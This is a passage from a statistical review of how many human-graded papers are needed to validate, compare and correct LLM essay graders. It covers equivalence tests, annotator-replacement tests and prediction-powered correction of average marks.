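
Most of the rows match closely. The formula uses the average bias across the two parts of a dataset, so a difference in bias between the parts could easily explain the exceptions. The figures would probably have been much more erratic if the samples had grown by five real essays at a time.

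If this reading is right, early stopping did little harm, because thousands of essays had already established the size of the bias. But the reported numbers would then give less assurance than they seem to. A department that marked 100 of its own essays for DREsS content would detect the bias only about half the time, because its estimate would be as likely to fall below the true value as above it.

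### When a handful of papers is enough

Fewer than sixty papers can show that a model is far too harsh if its bias is large compared with $s_d$, the variation in that bias from paper to paper. For the interval to exclude zero, the observed bias has to be at least 2.5 times $s_d$ with three papers, 1.24 times with five, 0.72 times with ten and 0.26 times with sixty. Llama's harshness on grammar was 1.65 times $s_d$, so five essays would usually be enough to detect it. GPT-4's leniency under Lundgren's basic prompt was 0.46 times $s_d$, so it would usually go undetected with ten essays.

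The papers also have to be typical of the class. When a model compresses the marks, as all three did in the psychology study, whether it marks too high or too low depends on the quality of the work. A lecturer who tested a prompt on five excellent essays would find the model consistently much too harsh, but would not find the same harshness in a class of average essays.

Noticing a bias is also much easier than measuring it. With five essays, the interval for Llama's harshness on grammar would run from about −1.8 to −0.3, so a teacher would know to raise the marks but not by how much. If a model is consistently harsh on a handful of papers, a teacher can tell almost nothing from them about whether it puts papers in the right order.

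### RAND's three non-experts

The number of graders, like the number of papers, limits what a study can establish. Dev and colleagues compared their automatic graders with three non-experts on each of two benchmarks. After a short training exercise, three administrative assistants each marked a separate set of 47 school essays, 141 in all. Three research assistants, none with more than introductory college biology, marked the same 48 biology answers. The researchers measured each grader's error against expert marks, as a share of the scale.

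On the essays, GPT-4.1's average error was 0.030 lower than the non-experts', with a standard error of 0.011. On the biology answers it was 0.015 lower, with a standard error of 0.021. Both differences were smaller than those the study was designed to detect reliably (0.035 for the essays and 0.080 for the biology answers). A significant result from such a study tends to overstate the difference, because an effect this small is more likely to reach significance when chance exaggerates it. The report gives the non-experts' average error on the essays as 0.159 in one place and 0.132 in another.

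More essays would not solve the main problem, which is that three assistants from one institution are weak evidence about non-expert graders in general. In the biology results, the gap between the non-experts and GPT-4.1 depends heavily on which individuals are compared. Without adjusting for who did the grading, the non-experts' average error was 0.187 and GPT-4.1's was 0.053 lower. With the adjustment, the non-expert baseline fell to 0.137 and the gap to 0.015, probably because the adjusted figure compares GPT-4.1 with just one of the three assistants. If so, the other two had an average error of about 0.21. Even if those two had identical average errors, the interval for non-experts in general would run from about 0.08 to 0.29, which easily includes GPT-4.1's error.

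Dev and colleagues call the exercise small and preliminary, and ask for larger samples. It supports the claim that GPT-4.1 did about as well as these particular people, or somewhat better. GPT-4.1 cost $0.19 for 47 essays, compared with $300 for a person who took five hours. This is not enough evidence on its own for their recommendation to replace or augment non-expert graders with automatic ones in large evaluations.

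### What a pilot is good for

In medical research, *What is a pilot or feasibility study?* defines a pilot as a miniature version of the main study that tests whether its parts work together. *A tutorial on pilot studies* warns that estimating a treatment's effect from a pilot can be dangerous because the sample is too small. Even so, 21 of the 26 pilots in a survey cited in *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* tested hypotheses. Lundgren's impression that a reference paper improved the marks was also an estimate of a treatment effect, so the same warning applies to it.

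A pilot can help to plan the main study. Sim (2019), in *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?*, distinguishes two numbers used to choose a sample size. A pilot can estimate the standard deviation, which is a matter of fact, but not the smallest difference that matters, which is a judgement. In grading, a pilot can therefore estimate $s_d$, but the department has to decide how large a bias it will tolerate.

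Three papers are too few even for that. If the errors are normally distributed, the true $s_d$ could be from about half to six times the observed value. With twelve papers, the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.7 times. Twelve per group is a common rule of thumb for pilots, but *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* says the number should depend on the pilot's purpose.

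Finding faults is a better use of a very small sample. *Pilot and feasibility studies come of age!* lists seven proper objectives, among them testing the protocol and the forms for collecting data. A grading pilot can similarly check that the files upload, that every reply contains a valid mark, that the model follows the output format, and how much each paper costs. If a fault affects a share $\pi$ of papers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ papers is

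$$1-(1-\pi)^n$$

| Share of papers affected | 3 papers | 10 papers | 60 papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | over 99% |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 95% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 45% |

*Sample size, power and effect size revisited* gives similar figures for surveys, where five interviews have a 0.83 probability of uncovering a problem that affects 30% of people. The same formula also gives the number of cases a pilot needs. *Perceptions of undergraduate medical students on artificial intelligence in medicine* used it to set a sample of 59 people for testing a questionnaire, which gives a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects one person in twenty.

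With the strict prompt, two models gave programming exams an average of 0.00 out of 35, a fault that would have been obvious from three scripts. Kim's prompt produced an impossible 8 on a seven-point scale for only 30 of 2,687 essays, so a random sample of three essays would have included one of those marks about 3% of the time, and a sample of sixty about half the time.

Lundgren's pilot revealed one practical problem with half marks. Two of GPT-4's twelve marks were 5.5, but he still did not specify in his main prompts whether half marks were allowed.

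## How many graded papers does a claim of alignment need?

Thirty human-graded papers can be enough to estimate a model's average bias to within half a grade on Lundgren's seven-point scale, but even several hundred may not be enough to show that the model is equally harsh on two groups of students. The number of papers needed depends on the claim, the margin of error the department will accept, and how much the gap between machine and human marks varies from paper to paper.

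For GPT-4 under Lundgren's basic prompt, that gap has a standard deviation ($s_d$) of about 1.41 grades. This estimate comes from only sixty essays, so the true value could be from 1.20 to 1.72. The number of papers needed to support a claim about bias grows with the square of $s_d$, so a calculated requirement of 120 papers could be as low as 90 or as high as 180.

### Measuring a bias, a correlation or a kappa

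Turning the formula for a confidence interval round gives the number of papers at which a 95% interval extends $\delta$ on either side of the estimate. For the bias, the correlation and Cohen's kappa, in that order:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,s_d}{\delta}\right)^2 \qquad n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,(1-r^2)}{\delta}\right)^2 \qquad n \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{\delta\,(1-P_e)}\right)^2 P_o(1-P_o)$$

Measuring the bias to within half a grade takes about 30 papers. Halving the margin quadruples the number, so a quarter of a grade takes about 120 papers, and a tenth of a grade takes about 770. On the hundred-point scale of the UK psychology degrees, where $s_d$ is about 9 marks, measuring the bias to within one mark takes about 310 papers.

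Strong correlations take fewer papers to measure than weak ones. Measuring a correlation to within about 0.1 takes about 100 papers if the correlation is 0.7 and about 320 if it is 0.3. The interval around 0.7 is slightly lopsided, running from 0.58 to 0.79. A department doesn't know in advance how strong the correlation will be, so it is safer to plan for a weak one.

Under Lundgren's basic prompt, exact agreement was 35% and kappa was 0.18, which implies chance agreement of about 21%. At those values, it takes about 140 papers to measure kappa to within 0.1. It takes far more papers when most of them get the same mark. If two graders each fail 10% of papers, they will agree by chance on 82% of pass/fail decisions, and measuring a kappa of 0.5 to within 0.1 will take about 970 papers.

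*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2025) derives a Chernoff bound on the number of human marks needed to estimate the intraclass correlation (ICC). With at least that many papers, the chance of an error larger than $\delta$ stays below a chosen level. The bound assumes that the scores are normally distributed, that the sample is large, and that the true ICC is not close to 1. GPT-4's marks under the criteria prompt fit the first assumption badly because they clustered at 5.

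A guarantee also requires more papers. With two graders, the ICC has about the same standard error as a correlation, so an ordinary 95% interval needs the same 100 or 320 papers. With that standard error, the textbook Chernoff bound for a normally distributed estimate requires about 190 or 610.

### Comparing two prompts

Differences between prompts are often small, so detecting them takes more papers. Two of Lundgren's prompts matched the teachers on 27% of essays and the basic prompt on 35%. Suppose a department wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (statisticians call that chance the power of the test). With both prompts marking the same papers, the number needed depends on $q$, the share of papers on which only one prompt matches the teacher, and on $\Delta$, the difference in exact agreement:

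$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If $q$ is 30%, with only the better prompt matching the teacher on 19% of papers and only the worse one on 11%, the department needs about 365 papers. With 60, it would detect the difference only about one time in five. Lundgren doesn't report $q$, and the department would need about 240 papers if $q$ is 20% and about 490 if it is 40%. Testing each prompt on a separate set of papers would take many more, about 520 per prompt.

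### Showing that a bias is small

Lundgren reports that three of his four prompts produced mean marks "statistically indistinguishable" from the human mean. This does not by itself show agreement, because the ordinary test can also fail to find a difference when the sample is small. With three papers, nearly any grader would be statistically indistinguishable from a teacher, so relying on this test favors studies with fewer papers.

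The wording also favors the prompt with reference papers, because Lundgren's table marks only differences significant at the 1% level. If that prompt's published correlation is right, its bias is significant at the usual 5% level in a test that pairs the two marks for each essay.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before looking at any marks, the department fixes a margin $\Delta$, the smallest bias it would consider unacceptable. The hypothesis that the data must overturn is that the true bias $\beta$ is at least that large:

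$$H_0: |\beta| \ge \Delta \qquad H_1: |\beta| < \Delta$$

The model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the bias lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for each limit, each at the 5% level. A small sample now counts against the model because it makes the interval too wide to fit between the limits.

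| Prompt | 90% interval for the bias | Within 0.25? | Within 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | −0.22 to 0.38 | No | Yes |
| References | 0.06 to 0.64 | No | No |
| Everything | −0.10 to 0.54 | No | No |

None of the three "indistinguishable" prompts passes at a quarter of a grade. With $s_d$ at 1.41, sixty essays leave an interval of about 0.30 on either side, so even an observed bias of exactly zero would fail. If the true bias is zero, a 90% chance of passing takes

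$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+1.645)\,s_d}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

or about 350 papers for a margin of 0.25. If the model really is a tenth of a grade too generous, the number rises to about 760, because less room remains between the true bias and the limit.

A non-inferiority test checks only one limit, so it suits a department that, for example, wants to rule out harshness but doesn't mind a little generosity. With the same margin and power, and again assuming no true bias, it takes about 275 papers.

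The margin is a judgement about how much error students should have to accept. If a model gives only whole grades and its errors all go the same way, a bias of 0.25 puts a quarter of the papers one grade out. The department has to set the margin before seeing any results, since anyone who has already seen an interval can choose a margin that contains it. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether shuffling the answer options changed four models' accuracy on 100 medical exam questions. For three of them, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy lay within five percentage points of zero. Afrasyab labels the check as post hoc, and a post hoc check is weaker evidence than the same result with a margin set in advance.

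A model can pass an equivalence test on the mean without being able to tell better papers from worse ones. With 500 essays like Lundgren's and an equivalence margin of a quarter of a grade, a model that gave every essay a 5 would pass about nine times in ten.

### Noise in the human mark

As with Lundgren's essays, noise in a single human mark limits the correlation that even a perfect grader can reach. Averaging several teachers' marks raises the limit. If the teachers' errors are independent of one another and of the machine's marks, the correlation that a study observes is

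$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_k} \qquad \rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the machine's correlation with the average mark that many teachers would give, $\rho$ is the correlation between two markers, and $k$ is the number of markers whose marks the study averages. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation is at most $\sqrt{\rho_k}$. The rows below use three of the correlations that Corsi and colleagues cite for human markers.

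| Correlation between two markers | Cap with one mark per paper | Cap with two | Cap with three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A machine could beat the cap only by reproducing a particular marker's quirks, as it might if its prompt contained that marker's graded examples.

A study with one mark per paper can't show which row of the table applies to it. Even fifty double-marked papers leave a lot of doubt. If the two sets of marks correlated at 0.47, the 95% interval would run from 0.22 to 0.66, and the cap for a single mark could be from 0.47 to 0.81.

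For measuring bias, it is more efficient to have a second teacher mark different papers than re-mark the same ones. If two teachers' marks correlate at 0.47, averaging them reduces $s_d$ from 1.41 to about 1.19, so a margin of a quarter of a grade takes 88 papers instead of 123. But marking 88 papers twice takes 176 marks. A second teacher is also useful because one teacher's marks only measure the machine's bias relative to that teacher, who may be unusually strict, and having the same teacher mark more papers doesn't correct for this.

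A claim that a machine agrees with teachers as well as they agree with one another requires papers marked by two teachers. One test compares the machine's average distance from the first teacher's marks with the second teacher's average distance from them on the same papers. If the teachers' marks correlate at 0.47 and all errors are normally distributed, about 160 double-marked papers give 90% power to show that the machine's average error is at most a quarter of a grade larger than the second teacher's.

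But a useless machine that gives every paper the average mark can be closer to each teacher than the teachers are to each other. This happens whenever the marks of two equally strict teachers correlate at less than 0.5. The typical (RMSE) distance between the teachers is $s_h\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, or 1.51 grades at a correlation of 0.47, while the machine is only 1.47 grades away from each of them.

### Thresholds in use

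The best-known criteria for automated essay scoring come from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer, researchers at ETS. Machine and human marks should have a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) and a correlation of at least 0.70, and their agreement should be no more than 0.10 lower than the agreement between two human markers. The mean machine and human marks should differ by no more than 0.15 standard deviations overall, or 0.10 within any subgroup of candidates.

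The 0.70 threshold is based on the rough idea that signal should outweigh noise, since at that correlation one set of marks accounts for about half the variance in the other ($0.7^2 = 0.49$). The threshold stays the same however reliable the human marks are, so where two markers correlate at only 0.47, a perfect grader compared with one of them would reach 0.69 and narrowly fail. Comparing the model's agreement with humans to the agreement between humans takes this reliability into account, but requires two people to mark the same papers.

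A bad grader can meet the 0.70 criterion by chance on a small sample. When the machine's marks have the same mean and spread as the human marks, QWK equals the correlation, so the formulas for correlation apply. A grader whose true QWK is 0.60 will reach 0.70 on about one in eleven samples of sixty papers, and on almost one in four samples of twenty. A stricter rule requires the lower end of the 90% interval to exceed 0.70. Under that rule, a grader with a true QWK of 0.80 needs about 160 papers for a 90% chance of passing, and one with a true QWK of 0.75 needs about 770.

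On Lundgren's scale, 0.15 standard deviations is 0.22 of a grade, and an equivalence test with that margin takes about 445 papers. The subgroup limit is 0.15 of a grade, and testing against it takes about 1,000 papers per subgroup.

Arawjo sets a much lower threshold for studies that combine human and machine scores. By this standard, a model is too poor to use if its squared correlation with human raters is below 0.2, which means a correlation below about 0.45. All four of Lundgren's prompts have correlations below that level, but each one's 95% interval extends above it, so sixty essays are too few to show whether the prompts meet even this lower threshold.

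#### Tests for replacing a human marker

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether using a model is at least as good as recruiting another person. The test needs three or more people who have marked the same papers. It leaves out one of them at a time and checks, paper by paper, whether the model or the left-out person is closer to the others. If $p_m$ is the share of papers on which the model is at least as close and $p_h$ is the share on which the person is (ties count towards both), the model beats that person when the data reject

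$$H_0: p_m \le p_h - \varepsilon$$

The model passes if it beats at least half of the human graders, after a correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues set the allowance $\varepsilon$ according to the cost of human work, at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 and no ties, a model can pass even when the teacher is closer on almost 60% of papers.

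They recommend 50 to 100 items and treat 30 as the minimum for the usual version of the test. In their experiments, the best model for each dataset usually passed within 100 items when $\varepsilon$ was 0.2, and typically needed 100 to 150 when it was 0.1. On three of the ten datasets, the best model failed regardless of the number of items. Models that pass with so few items are often better than the people they are tested against. A model that is only as good as the teachers, with no ties, would need about 215 papers when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, and about 860 when it is 0.1, to have a 90% chance of beating any given teacher, even before the correction.

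Low agreement among the human graders can also let a poor grader pass this test. Suppose three teachers' marks correlate at 0.47, with normally distributed errors and the same spread as Lundgren's marks. On about 51% of papers, a machine that always gives the average mark would be closer to the other two teachers' marks than the left-out teacher would be. With 150 papers and $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the machine would probably pass.

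Calderon and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in ratings of machine-written summaries. Of the six models they tested, Mistral-v3 had the lowest correlation with the human ratings (0.12), but the highest average share of items on which it was at least as close to the other raters as the left-out person was (0.62). GPT-4o had a higher correlation (0.54) but a lower share (0.48). No model passed the test on that dataset without examples in the prompt. The researchers attribute the anomaly partly to an imbalance in the ratings and propose an adjustment for it.

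Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, avoid this weakness by using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Their test doesn't require the same people to mark every paper, which makes it easier for a department to use. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the papers, with replacement, and three human marks for each.
2. Replace one of the three marks with the model's mark.
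3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times. The model passes if the mixed panel's alpha is within the allowed margin of the human one, or above it, in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha). If the three teachers' alpha is 0.47, the mixed panel's alpha can drop to about 0.42 and still pass. A machine that always gives 5 would lower it to about 0.24 and fail.

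In simulations, models that were better than the human markers passed the test 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. Models that were worse than the markers passed less than 5% of the time. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement between the human markers (alpha) is below 0.2, because even a model that answered at random started to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Each item needs at least three human marks, so a department using 100 items would have to pay for at least 300 marks.

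Across 20 real datasets and 18 models, 35% of the 201 combinations passed the test with a standard prompt. This rose to 47% with the prompting technique that worked best for each model, but that figure is inflated because the best technique was chosen using the same items. Results from the one dataset with known correct answers support the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

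### Rare grades, subgroups and shared assignments

Random samples contain few papers with very high or very low marks. To measure the machine's average error at one particular human grade to within a quarter of a grade, a department needs about 22 papers with that grade. That is far fewer than 123, because the human mark is the same on all of them. But if only 5% of papers get that grade, the department needs a random sample of about 440 papers to find 22.

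Picking equal numbers of papers from each grade reduces the number of papers needed but distorts overall measures of agreement. If GPT-4's marks rise steadily with the teachers', a correlation of 0.30 on Lundgren's essays would become about 0.39 on a set spread evenly from 1 to 7, even though GPT-4 marks no better. Overall measures from such a set need reweighting to match the mix of grades in the real class.

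Testing a claim about fairness takes more papers because it compares two biases, each with its own error. Measuring the difference in bias between two equally large groups of students to within a quarter of a grade takes about 490 papers, four times as many as measuring a single bias to the same precision. If one group makes up only 10% of a random sample, it takes about 1,365 papers.

Overall agreement can also be good when agreement on individual criteria varies widely. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Jane Paik Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. A claim about each criterion of a rubric therefore needs enough papers to assess the criterion with the weakest agreement.

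Papers on the same assignment provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated papers, because a model that is harsh on one answer to a question tends to be harsh on the others. If the papers come in groups of $m$, and the assignment accounts for a share $\rho_c$ of the variation in the differences between machine and human marks, then $n$ papers are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho_c}$$

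If $\rho_c$ (another intraclass correlation) is 0.1, 300 papers, 30 from each of ten assignments, give about as much information as 77 independent papers. Adding more papers from the same ten assignments could never raise that number above 100. To measure the bias to within a quarter of a grade, a department would need 480 papers if it took 30 from each of 16 assignments, but only 240 if it took ten from each of 24.

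*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses the same formula to count independent votes and credits it to Kish (1965). Corsi and colleagues report that the 761 psychology papers came from 87 assignments. If $\rho_c$ were 0.1 there too, they would count as at most about 430 independent papers.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that this problem made almost no difference in votes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, because users rarely submit the same prompt. Coursework is the opposite case, since a whole class answers the same few questions. Afrasyab's data had a similar structure, with 50 responses to 33 distinct prompts, so he resampled whole prompts instead of single responses to get accurate confidence intervals.

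Choosing the papers carefully can reduce the number needed. In *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), several models other than the judge first score every text. The method then draws 20 random subsets and picks the one on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full collection. People mark only that subset. Compared with using a random subset, this reduced the average error in estimates of correlation-type measures by 18.7% and the number of human marks needed by 32.5%.

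At that rate, a department would need about 68 papers instead of 100. The reduction depends on the models disagreeing with one another in much the same way as they disagree with people, which the shared errors in the psychology study give reason to doubt. The method helped less in deciding whether a judge clears a preset threshold, which is the decision a department faces. On that task, it beat random selection in 65% of comparisons.

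### Sample sizes in published studies

Kim observes that studies validating model judges do not typically justify their sample sizes. The largest synthesis on essay scoring, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. It tabulates features of each study such as the writers' education level, the language and the type of rubric, but not the number of essays.

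Most of the agreement figures Li and colleagues found, either QWK or correlations, were between 0.30 and 0.80, and many fell below the 0.70 benchmark. They did not calculate an average, partly because some studies report only their best result while others report a mean or a range. In one study, QWK ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and dataset. The best result picked from such a range tends to overstate agreement, an effect known as the winner's curse.

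The 65 studies are also less independent than they look. Li and colleagues describe an earlier review of 29 studies, 14 of which used the same public collection of American school essays (ASAP) and five of which used the same TOEFL essays. Agreement tended to be higher on these standard collections than on smaller sets of classroom writing. Only seven of the 65 studies used essays written to show knowledge of a subject, the kind that most university departments mark.

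Studies vary widely in size. The last column shows what the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 would be if every graded paper counted as independent evidence.

| Study | Human-graded papers | Interval around a correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pol and Xie | 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| Kay and colleagues | 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| Lundgren | 60 | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| Dev and colleagues, essays | 235 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
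| Corsi and colleagues, test set | 608 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| Kim's fifteen prompts | 2,687 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Kucia and colleagues, ASAP 2.0 | 24,728 | 0.49 to 0.51 |

The largest samples mostly come from public collections of school or language-learner essays. They measure agreement on those essays very precisely, but a department with its own questions and markers still needs to check agreement on its own graded papers.

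### Claims, margins and papers

The numbers below are approximate. Unless a row gives other conditions, they assume $s_d = 1.41$ grades, independent papers, one human mark per paper and, for tests, 90% power.

| Claim | Margin | Papers needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The average bias is known | ±0.5 grade | 30 |
| The average bias is known | ±0.25 grade | 120 |
| The average bias is known | ±0.1 grade | 770 |
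| The bias is acceptably small, if it is really zero | 0.25 grade | 350 |
| The bias is acceptably small, if it is really 0.1 | 0.25 grade | 760 |
| A correlation of about 0.7 is known | ±0.1 | 100 |
| A correlation of about 0.3 is known | ±0.1 | 320 |
| A kappa of about 0.18 is known | ±0.1 | 140 |
| QWK exceeds 0.70, if it is really 0.80 | Lower end of the 90% interval above 0.70 | 160 |
| One prompt raises exact agreement from 27% to 35% | 80% power, and only one prompt matches the teacher on 30% of papers | 365 |
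| The machine is as close to a teacher as another teacher is | 0.25 grade of average error | 160, with two human marks each |
| The model could replace a human marker (*AltRA-Test*) | A tenth of human disagreement | 100, with three human marks each |
| The bias on one rare grade is known | ±0.25 grade, for a grade that 5% of papers get | 440 |
| The difference in bias between two equal groups is known | ±0.25 grade | 490 |
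| The average bias is known, with 30 papers per assignment | ±0.25 grade, intraclass correlation of 0.1 | 480, from 16 assignments |

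## How should a limited set of human grades be used?

A department with a hundred human grades can use them in two ways. It can check that a model agrees with its graders, and then report results from the model's marks alone. Or it can use the human grades in the final calculation to correct the model's marks.

Researchers often use human grades only to check the model. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which GPT-5-mini graded the participants' answers. The researchers graded a random sample by hand as a check, but used GPT-5-mini's scores as the outcomes in their analysis. Jane Paik Kim of Stanford University objects that this kind of study discards the human grades once the model has passed the check, which leaves the model's errors in the results.

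GPT-4's marks under Lundgren's basic prompt were 0.65 grades too high on average, and sixty human grades are enough to estimate that bias only to within ±0.37. If GPT-4 marked 2,000 essays with this prompt, the usual formula would give their average mark a margin of error of only ±0.03. A department that subtracted 0.65 from that average and still reported ±0.03 would be claiming more than ten times the precision it has.

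### Correcting an average mark

Keeping the human grades takes four steps:

1. The machine marks all $N$ papers.
2. People mark a random sample of $n$ of them.
3. For each sampled paper, the department subtracts the machine mark from the human mark, and then averages these differences.
4. It adds that average difference to the machine's average over all the papers.

As a formula, with $S$ for the sample:

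$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(h_i - m_i)$$

Suppose a machine marks ten essays and a lecturer marks four of them, chosen at random.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Lecturer | | 5 | | | 6 | | 6 | | 4 | |

The machine's average is 5.7. The lecturer's four marks differ from the machine's by −1, 0, −1 and −1, an average of −0.75, so the corrected average is 4.95. The lecturer's four marks alone average 5.25. The corrected average is lower than this because the machine gave the sampled essays an average of 6.0, which suggests that the lecturer happened to draw slightly better essays than the rest.

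Over all the samples the lecturer could have drawn, the correction is right on average, however biased the machine is. A single sample can still miss, so the result needs an interval. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its current name and trace this estimator to survey sampling. In their version the machine's average comes only from the $N$ papers without a human grade, and the 95% interval is

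$$\hat\mu \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_d^2}{n}+\frac{s_m^2}{N}}$$

With thousands of machine-marked papers, the second term almost vanishes and the width of the interval depends on $s_d$, the spread of the differences. The width from the human grades alone would depend on $s_h$, the spread of the human marks, so the correction helps only if $s_d$ is smaller than $s_h$. With Lundgren's basic prompt, $s_d$ is only slightly smaller (1.41 against 1.47), and with his "everything" prompt it is slightly larger (1.48), so using the machine's marks from that prompt would make the estimate a little less precise.

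A weight on the machine's marks solves this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the weighted version, which multiplies every machine mark in the formula by a number $\lambda$. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and a well-chosen one guarantees that the result is no less precise than the human grades alone. When the machine has marked a very large number of papers, the best choice and the resulting variance are

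$$\lambda = r\,\frac{s_h}{s_m} \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{s_h^2\,(1-r^2)}{n}$$

The variance of the corrected average depends on the machine's marks only through their correlation with the human marks, not through their bias or spread. A prompt is therefore useful here if it raises that correlation. Full grading criteria mostly changed the level of the marks and left their order alone, so they would hardly improve a corrected average. Similar graded examples would improve it for short answers, where they raised the correlation.

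The method also works for a pass rate if each mark is replaced with 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected rate is unbiased at any sample size.

### How many human grades the machine can save

Kim treats the problem as one of missing data. In her two-stage design, the machine marks every paper at the first stage and people mark a subsample at the second, so most of the human marks are missing. She fills the gaps with a doubly robust estimator, which for an average mark is

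$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat h_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\,(h_i-\hat h_i)\right]$$

Here $\hat h_i$ is the human mark predicted from the machine's mark, $\delta_i$ is 1 if a person marked the paper and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the paper was picked for human marking. If that chance is one in ten, each human-marked paper stands in for ten. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. The department sets the probabilities itself, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. If every paper has the same chance of being picked and the prediction is the machine's mark itself, the estimator is the same as the four-step correction.

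To plan a study, the department first decides how many human grades, $n^*$, would give the precision it wants if it had no machine. It then looks for a cheaper combination with the same variance. With the human marks' variance $\sigma^2$, the share of papers marked by people $\pi = n/N$, and the squared correlation $R^2$ between the human marks and the predictions, Kim's condition is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^*} \approx \frac{1}{N}\left[\sigma^2 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\sigma^2(1-R^2)\right]$$

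The first term in the brackets is the variance if people had marked all $N$ papers, and the second is the penalty for the papers they did not mark. Solving for the number of human grades gives

$$n \approx \frac{n^*(1-R^2)}{1-R^2\,n^*/N}$$

In Kim's example, a department wants the precision of 200 human grades and $R^2$ is 0.70. If the machine marks 2,000 papers, the department needs only 65 human grades. Marking more papers by machine reduces that number less and less, because it cannot fall below $n^*(1-R^2)$, which is 60 here.

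An $R^2$ of 0.70 means a correlation of 0.84, which is higher than most of the studies of essays have found. The table applies the formula to some correlations from earlier sections, again for the precision of 200 human grades and 2,000 machine-marked papers. (The three university figures are rank correlations, so those rows are approximate.)

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | $R^2$ | Human grades needed |
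| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 on Lundgren's essays, basic prompt | 0.30 | 0.09 | 184 |
| Best method at Manchester Metropolitan | 0.43 | 0.18 | 167 |
| Best method at Nottingham | 0.48 | 0.23 | 158 |
| Best method at Cambridge | 0.68 | 0.46 | 113 |
| GPT-4o on short answers, with similar graded examples | 0.82 | 0.67 | 71 |

The plan's weak point is its reliance on a pilot to estimate $R^2$. If a pilot of thirty papers gives an $R^2$ of 0.70, the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.85, and the number of human grades needed could be from about 34 to about 112. If the pilot overestimates $R^2$, the plan will call for too few human grades. For example, if the true $R^2$ is 0.50, the 65 human grades planned for an $R^2$ of 0.70 will have the precision of about 126 human grades instead of 200. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low $R^2$ or calculating the number of grades needed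 for a range of values.

Arawjo uses the same relationship in the other direction, to calculate what a given set of human grades is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-R^2\,(1-n/N)}$$

Combining 30 human grades with 1,000 machine-marked papers gives an average about as precise as one from 49 human grades if $R^2$ is 0.4, or 37 if it is 0.2. One researcher recommends aiming for an $R^2$ of at least 0.4 and rules out machines below 0.2, because in his simulations the gain at 0.2 was sometimes only 6%. Kim argues that even a modest $R^2$ saves some human work. They disagree about whether the saving justifies the effort, since the corrected average is valid either way. Machine marks are cheap, but a department also has to set up the marking and estimate the weight, which is probably not worth the trouble to save 16 grades out of 200.

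*Regression for the Mean* (Eyre and Madras, 2024) found that with very few human labels, the correction performs poorly, and sometimes worse than the human labels alone. Partly for that reason, Arawjo's software applies its 15-item minimum to human labels too, and he recommends at least 30 for each group in a comparison.

#### A test on 26,000 essays

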